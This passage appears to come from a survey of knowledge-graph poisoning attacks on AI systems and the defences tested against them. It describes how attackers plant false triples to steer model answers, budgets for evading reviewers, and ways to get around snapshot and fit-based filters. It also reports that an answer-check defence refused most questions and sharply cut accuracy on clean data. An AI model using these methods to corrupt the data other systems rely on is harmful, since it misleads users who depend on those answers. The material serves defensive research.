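The exact peak is uncertain, especially on Wikidata. With 208 questions, the difference between 5.6% and 11.4% is only about 12 questions, and the rates fall, rise and fall again. On DBpedia, three deletions did almost as well as seven.

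ROAR's backdoor attacks also became less effective with a large budget of 200 false triples. When the attacker could also add misleading conditions to the question, Xi and colleagues found that the attack came close to its best with 50 to 100 false triples and one or two added conditions. In one comparison, a single added condition raised the planted answer's Hits@5 by 44 percentage points without any false triples, and adding 50 false triples brought it to 58%.

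This is probably because ROAR chooses triples greedily, taking those that score best individually without checking how they work together. Suppose the plan is to move BusyBox to −4. The best 100 triples all pull it towards −4, but the next 100 fit less well and pull it towards −1. If all 200 pull equally hard and nothing else does, BusyBox ends up at −2.5. Xi and colleagues suggest that such interference caused the decline, along with errors in converting planned positions into triples.

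Zhang and colleagues found a weaker form of the same pattern when they attacked TransE on WN18. More edits kept lowering the target facts' scores, but by less and less, because the attacker had already made the most effective ones.

### Edits that serve many questions

When questions share facts, an attack can need fewer edits than the number per question suggests. Xi and colleagues tested ROAR on about 1,800 questions containing the trigger for each graph, and used the same 100 false triples for all of them, or one for every 18 questions. At the KG-RAG attack's rate of 20 per question, 1,800 questions would take 36,000. ROAR's attacker gives up some control, because every question with the trigger has the same planted answer.

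In KG-RAG attacks too, one edit could affect several questions. The experiment uses a separate subgraph for each question, so an attacker has to insert a false triple about Chile's languages again for every question that depends on them. In a single shared graph, the attacker would need to insert it only once, and the total for WebQSP would probably be below 32,560.

One edit to a company's graph can also reach many people. *Oracle Poisoning* gives the example of an organisation where hundreds of developers consult the same graph through their agents. Everyone who asks for the latest version of the library gets the same fake release until someone removes the entry, so the number of wrong answers from one edit depends on how often people ask.

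### Are larger attacks easier to notice?

Zhao and colleagues warn that more false triples would make their attack easier to detect, though they don't measure by how much. A simple calculation gives a sense of the scale. If a reviewer has a chance p of noticing each false triple, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one of n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, the chance is 1% for one triple, 18% for 20, 63% for 100 and practically 100% for the 32,560 triples.

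Real edits aren't independent. If one account made them all, a reviewer who catches one can find the rest in the account's history. Edits to a single page also stand out. Thirteen new triples about the large city might arrive among many other changes, but even two about the small town would increase its total from four to six.

An indirect attack avoids the target's own page but needs more edits. On FB15k, Zhang and colleagues allowed 60 additions per target for the indirect attack and eight for the direct one. If the chance of any one edit being noticed is small, the indirect attack is therefore safer only if each of its edits is at least 7.5 times less likely to be noticed.

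Larger budgets can also affect other questions more, although LoSA's side effects barely grew. F1 on the questions it didn't target fell from 0.985 with three deletions to 0.978 with seven, a drop that an operator would be unlikely to notice.

Extra edits sometimes make the attack more convincing to the model. *Oracle Poisoning* pasted the invented sanitiser into the prompt on its own, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never accepted it in 30 trials. Adding a fake code review and a fake security test raised acceptance to 53%. Adding a fake audit and a fake code scan as well raised it to 80%, although this second increase could be due to chance. When the data came from a tool, the model accepted the three-node chain every time without this supporting evidence. An attacker who needs such evidence has to leave more false entries in the graph, where an auditor can check whether the review or the test took place.

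## Which defences have been tested, and what did they cost?

The simplest defence is to remove the attacker's write access. *Oracle Poisoning* recommends making the agents' shared account read-only, which blocks the most direct route of attack whichever language model the agents use. This causes no false alarms and usually takes a single configuration change. The researchers ran no experiment on it, since the result follows from how database permissions work.

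An attacker who knew that agents had read-only access would look for another way to change the graph, such as through an administrator's account or the process that loads data. The restriction also blocks agents that have a good reason to write to the graph, such as those that store their memories in it. It would not work for a site like Wikidata, which depends on open editing.

### Checking a fact's history

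The abstract of *Oracle Poisoning* lists five defences, while the main text lists six. The researchers tested every defence except read-only access on language models. For one defence, they showed the models an earlier snapshot of the graph beside the current one. When the invented sanitiser was missing from the earlier snapshot, the models flagged it as recent and suspicious.

Snapshots hardly helped when the attacker altered the record of a real function instead of adding a new one. GPT-5-mini accepted the altered record in 28 of 29 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it in all 30. The models treated the change as an ordinary software update. An attacker who knew about the snapshots could therefore get around them by changing existing entries. Snapshots could also cause false alarms, because a genuine function written after the snapshot was taken would be missing from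 it.

The researchers propose a stronger version in which each entry carries a signature tying it to the data import or code change it came from. A false entry would have no valid signature, and altering a real entry would invalidate its signature. They give no test results for this proposal. AURA also separates true facts from false ones, using secret-key tags, but in that case the owner knows from the start which facts are false.

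### Removing the facts that fit worst

If a system learns from the graph, a defender can try to remove false triples before they do harm. Xi and colleagues tested a filter against ROAR, their attack on multi-step logical queries. The filter measures how well each fact fits the model's vectors and removes the worst-fitting share. The table shows how much filtering reduced Hits@5 on questions without the attacker's trigger.

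| Questions | Nothing removed | 10% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 100% | 93% | 72% |
| Diagnosis | 87% | 84% | 67% |
| Freebase | 70% | 66% | 48% |

On vulnerability questions, removing 30% of the facts instead of 10% lowered the planted answer's Hits@5 by 23 percentage points. It also lowered Hits@5 on ordinary questions by 21 points. The attack's relative loss was larger, because its Hits@5 was only 55% without the filter. However, the cybersecurity graph has about 996,000 facts, so removing 30% would discard almost 300,000 of them to catch at most 100 false ones.

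ROAR is also well suited to evading this filter because it chooses its false triples with the same fit score. In the earlier number-line example, following "targeted by" from BusyBox's new position leads to 1. A false triple linking BusyBox to malware at 1 now fits perfectly, while the true triple linking it to Mirai at 4 is off by 3. If the poisoning has worked that well, the filter will remove the true triple first.

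Xi and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapted to the filter. They found that the filter had less effect on the combined attack, in which the attacker also adds misleading conditions to the question.

### Training on attacks

Xi and colleagues' other defence aims to teach the model to answer correctly despite those misleading conditions. They used ROAR to create a version of each training question with extra conditions, and paired it with the original right answer.

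Training on misleading questions can't stop an attack that uses only false triples. Such an attack changes the position of BusyBox while leaving the user's question unchanged, and the training doesn't move BusyBox back. Even against misleading conditions, the training worked best when it used more of them than the attacker did, so an attacker who knew the number could add more. It was also much less effective when the attacker would accept any wrong answer.

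A language model that reads a graph can instead practise on corrupted graphs. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *DMI-RAG*, trained one in two ways at once:

- They showed it answers based on clean and corrupted versions of a graph and trained it to prefer the first kind.
- They trained it to represent a clean subgraph and a harmless variation of it similarly, and a corrupted version differently.

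A second model learned to produce confusing but plausible corruptions, which became harder over three or four rounds. Removing this increase in difficulty worsened the results more than removing any other part of the method.

The researchers tested the model on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, after corrupting part of a graph drawn from Wikidata. The table shows what share of its exact matches each system lost. ATM, an earlier method of training against attacks, was the best of the alternatives.

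| Triples corrupted | ATM | DMI-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 8.9% |
| 30% | 29.9% | 13.9% |

When 30% of triples were corrupted, DMI-RAG's exact-match score fell from 46.2% to 39.8%, while the score of a model with ordinary fine-tuning fell from 38.2% to 19.5%. Training DMI-RAG took 3.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and each round ran for about 13 hours on 16 data-centre GPUs. DMI-RAG also took 38% longer to answer.

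These tests involve far more damage than most attackers could do, and damage of a different kind. Fei and colleagues divided the corruption equally among insertions, deletions and changed relations, and measured how many answers remained correct. In Zhao and colleagues' KG-RAG attack, a small number of false triples aimed at one question did much more harm on WebQSP than the same number of random ones. A model that tolerates widespread errors might still fail when four false triples target a single question.

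Fei and colleagues tested their defence in three scenarios where the attacker had full knowledge of it. They report that the defence remained effective and that the system kept detecting the corruption, but they don't say how many questions it answered wrongly under these attacks.

### Is there a guarantee against a fixed number of edits?

Tests can show only that particular attacks failed. A certified guarantee is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. Such guarantees are difficult to prove for embedding models because a limit on false triples doesn't translate easily into a limit on how far the vectors move.

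Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, set the limit on the vectors. They added random noise to entities' vectors during training and taught the model to predict the noise, so that it could correct for it. Their guarantee covers any movement of an entity's vector shorter than

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of how often the model answers correctly with noise added. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. If p is 84%, it equals about 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a radius of about 0.5. At 50% or below, there is no guarantee.

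In the simplified example of a small town with four true triples, one false triple moved the town's vector by 0.4 and two moved it by 0.67. A radius of 0.5 would cover one false triple but not two. The radius can be converted into a number of triples here only because the example holds every other vector fixed. Real retraining moves all the vectors, and the guarantee doesn't bound how far they move.

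The training helped a good deal against random noise. At the higher noise level, it raised the MRR of TuckER, one of the two embedding models Song and colleagues trained this way, from 0.141 to 0.286 on FB15k-237. But the share of test questions with any guarantee stayed at 25.3% for TuckER and rose only from 26.3% to 26.6% for HousE, the other model. The researchers tested noise rather than planted triples, so their tests included no attacker who could adapt to the defence.

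*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers a guarantee in triples. The system draws many random subgraphs, each keeping a share p of the graph's triples, gets an answer from each and takes a vote. If the winning answer has a share v of the votes, the number of edits the system is supposed to withstand is

log(v / (1 − v)) / (2 × |log(1 − p)|), rounded down

With 92% of the votes and 70% of the triples kept, this comes to 1.01, so the defence withstands one edit. Withstanding two would require more than 99% of the votes.

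Even the guarantee for one edit looks doubtful if the edit is an addition. When each subgraph keeps 70% of the triples, a planted triple enters about 70% of the subgraphs. If it changed the answer in all of them, the right answer would get only 92% of the votes from the remaining 30%, or about 28% of all votes, and could lose. Keeping 30% of the triples would be safer, because the right answer would still get at least 64% of the votes. But each answer would come from a much sparser graph, so the system would probably make more mistakes even without an attack, and 92% agreement would be harder to reach.

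### Filtering what the system retrieves

A retrieval system can filter out false facts when someone asks a question. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this defence. LightRAG answers from passages of text and from a graph that a language model extracts from them. He built a LightRAG knowledge base from official guidance on UK building regulations and wrote 150 questions, most of them about specific values such as the minimum width of a stair.

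The attacker plants documents rather than editing the graph directly. Without a defence, five planted passages per question produced the attacker's value for 33 of the 150 questions when the passages targeted the text, and for 22 when they targeted the graph. The test covered three defences against the graph attack, alone and in every combination.

1. A source filter ranks passages by α × similarity to the question + β × trust in the source − γ × oddity, where α, β and γ are fixed weights. Trust depends on whether the document is on an official list and matches the listed copy.
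2. A graph check compares numbers in the graph with a table of 145 authoritative values and removes links that contradict it. The table covers 74 of the 150 questions.
3. An answer check uses a small language model to test whether the cited evidence supports each sentence. If it doesn't, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to read the original document.

Six of the seven combinations met He's target of at least halving the attack's success rate and bringing it to 10% or less. The exception was presumably the graph check on its own. With all three defences, the attack never succeeded.

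Much of that success came from refusing to answer. Every combination that included the answer check refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on the clean graph fell by up to 74 percentage points. In the main tests, the answer check never detected a contradiction, only answers it couldn't confirm. An attack success rate of zero is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

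The source filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy in its main configuration, although a loss of up to 4.6 points was within the margin of error. Accuracy fell by 32 points in a variant that searched the graph differently. The filter checks whether a document is on an approved list but doesn't check its content, so a false document on the list would presumably pass.

It also checks only passages, not the descriptions of entities and relations in the graph. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the language model through those descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases where this could be measured. The planted text also reached the model this way, although this leak wasn't enough for the attack to succeed in the main tests.

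He also tested attackers who knew the defences. One reworded the planted text to rank better, another moved the false value to a quantity missing from the table, and a third placed the false claim beside a sentence that supported it. None gained anything against the full defence. It drops every unlisted document and refuses most questions, so clever wording is unlikely to help.

The graph check would carry over most easily to a graph that someone edits directly, because it examines links rather than text. But it can protect only facts that someone has already verified. The source filter would carry over if every triple recorded a trustworthy source. The answer check would be much weaker, because the cited evidence might be the false triple itself. For example, the false triple (Chile, official language, Dutch) fully supports the answer "Dutch".

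HoG-GRAG (He, 2026) looks for inconsistencies instead. It breaks a multi-hop question into ordered parts, checks each hop for signs of poisoning and removes the affected entities and relations. These steps work on the graph, so they should also apply to direct edits. They would probably be less useful when nothing in the graph contradicts the false fact, as with the invented sanitiser.

Labelling sources is a milder measure than excluding them. Liang and colleagues found, according to He, that credibility labels on source texts cut the success rate of their GRAGPoison attack from 89.2% to 45.7%. The system still retrieved the labelled text, and the language model often relied on it. Labels on triples could work the same way if the graph recorded who added each one.

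### Making the model doubt its answer

The last chance to stop a false fact comes when the model writes its answer. Some systems, such as GCR, have a separate model choose the answer, but that model still depends on the facts it receives. *Oracle Poisoning* tested a defence that needs no extra model: instructing models to verify every tool response independently and to treat outside data as potentially compromised. This had no measurable effect. The models acknowledged the instructions in their reasoning, then accepted the false data. When the graph was their only tool, as in the main trials, they could not verify anything.

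The researchers also tried two sceptical follow-up questions. In the specific one, they named the invented sanitiser and asked whether an attacker could have inserted it. In the general one, they asked the model to look for any problems with its evidence. The table shows how often each model then raised doubts in 30 trials.

| Model | Specific question, false data | General question, false data | General question, true data |
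|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

The general question is useless for detecting false data, because the models doubted true data exactly as often. The specific question looks much better, but a defender must already suspect a particular entry to ask it. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this question, so the models may simply have agreed with the suggestion. When the researchers pasted the data into the prompt instead of supplying it through a tool, the specific question worked only 43.3% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 26.7% on Gemini.

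Giving the agent a second source worked better. The researchers added a tool that searched the actual source code, where the sanitiser did not exist. With the graph alone, all three models had accepted the sanitiser every time. With both tools, Claude and Gemini never accepted it in ten trials each, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight. Most responses pointed out the contradiction and recommended further investigation. The samples are small, so even zero out of ten is compatible with a true acceptance rate of almost 30%.

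The second source has to be one that would contain the fact if it were true. The agent had earlier dismissed the sanitiser's absence from work records, which don't cover every code change. Its absence from the code itself is harder to dismiss. Many graphs have no equivalent source, and where one exists, checking it takes an extra search for each claim.

An attacker who knew about the second source could try to plant a matching false entry there. The researchers discuss this attack but didn't test it. In their example, the attacker would need to add a fake file to the company's code as well as a false entry to the graph, and code changes normally go through human review and automated checks.
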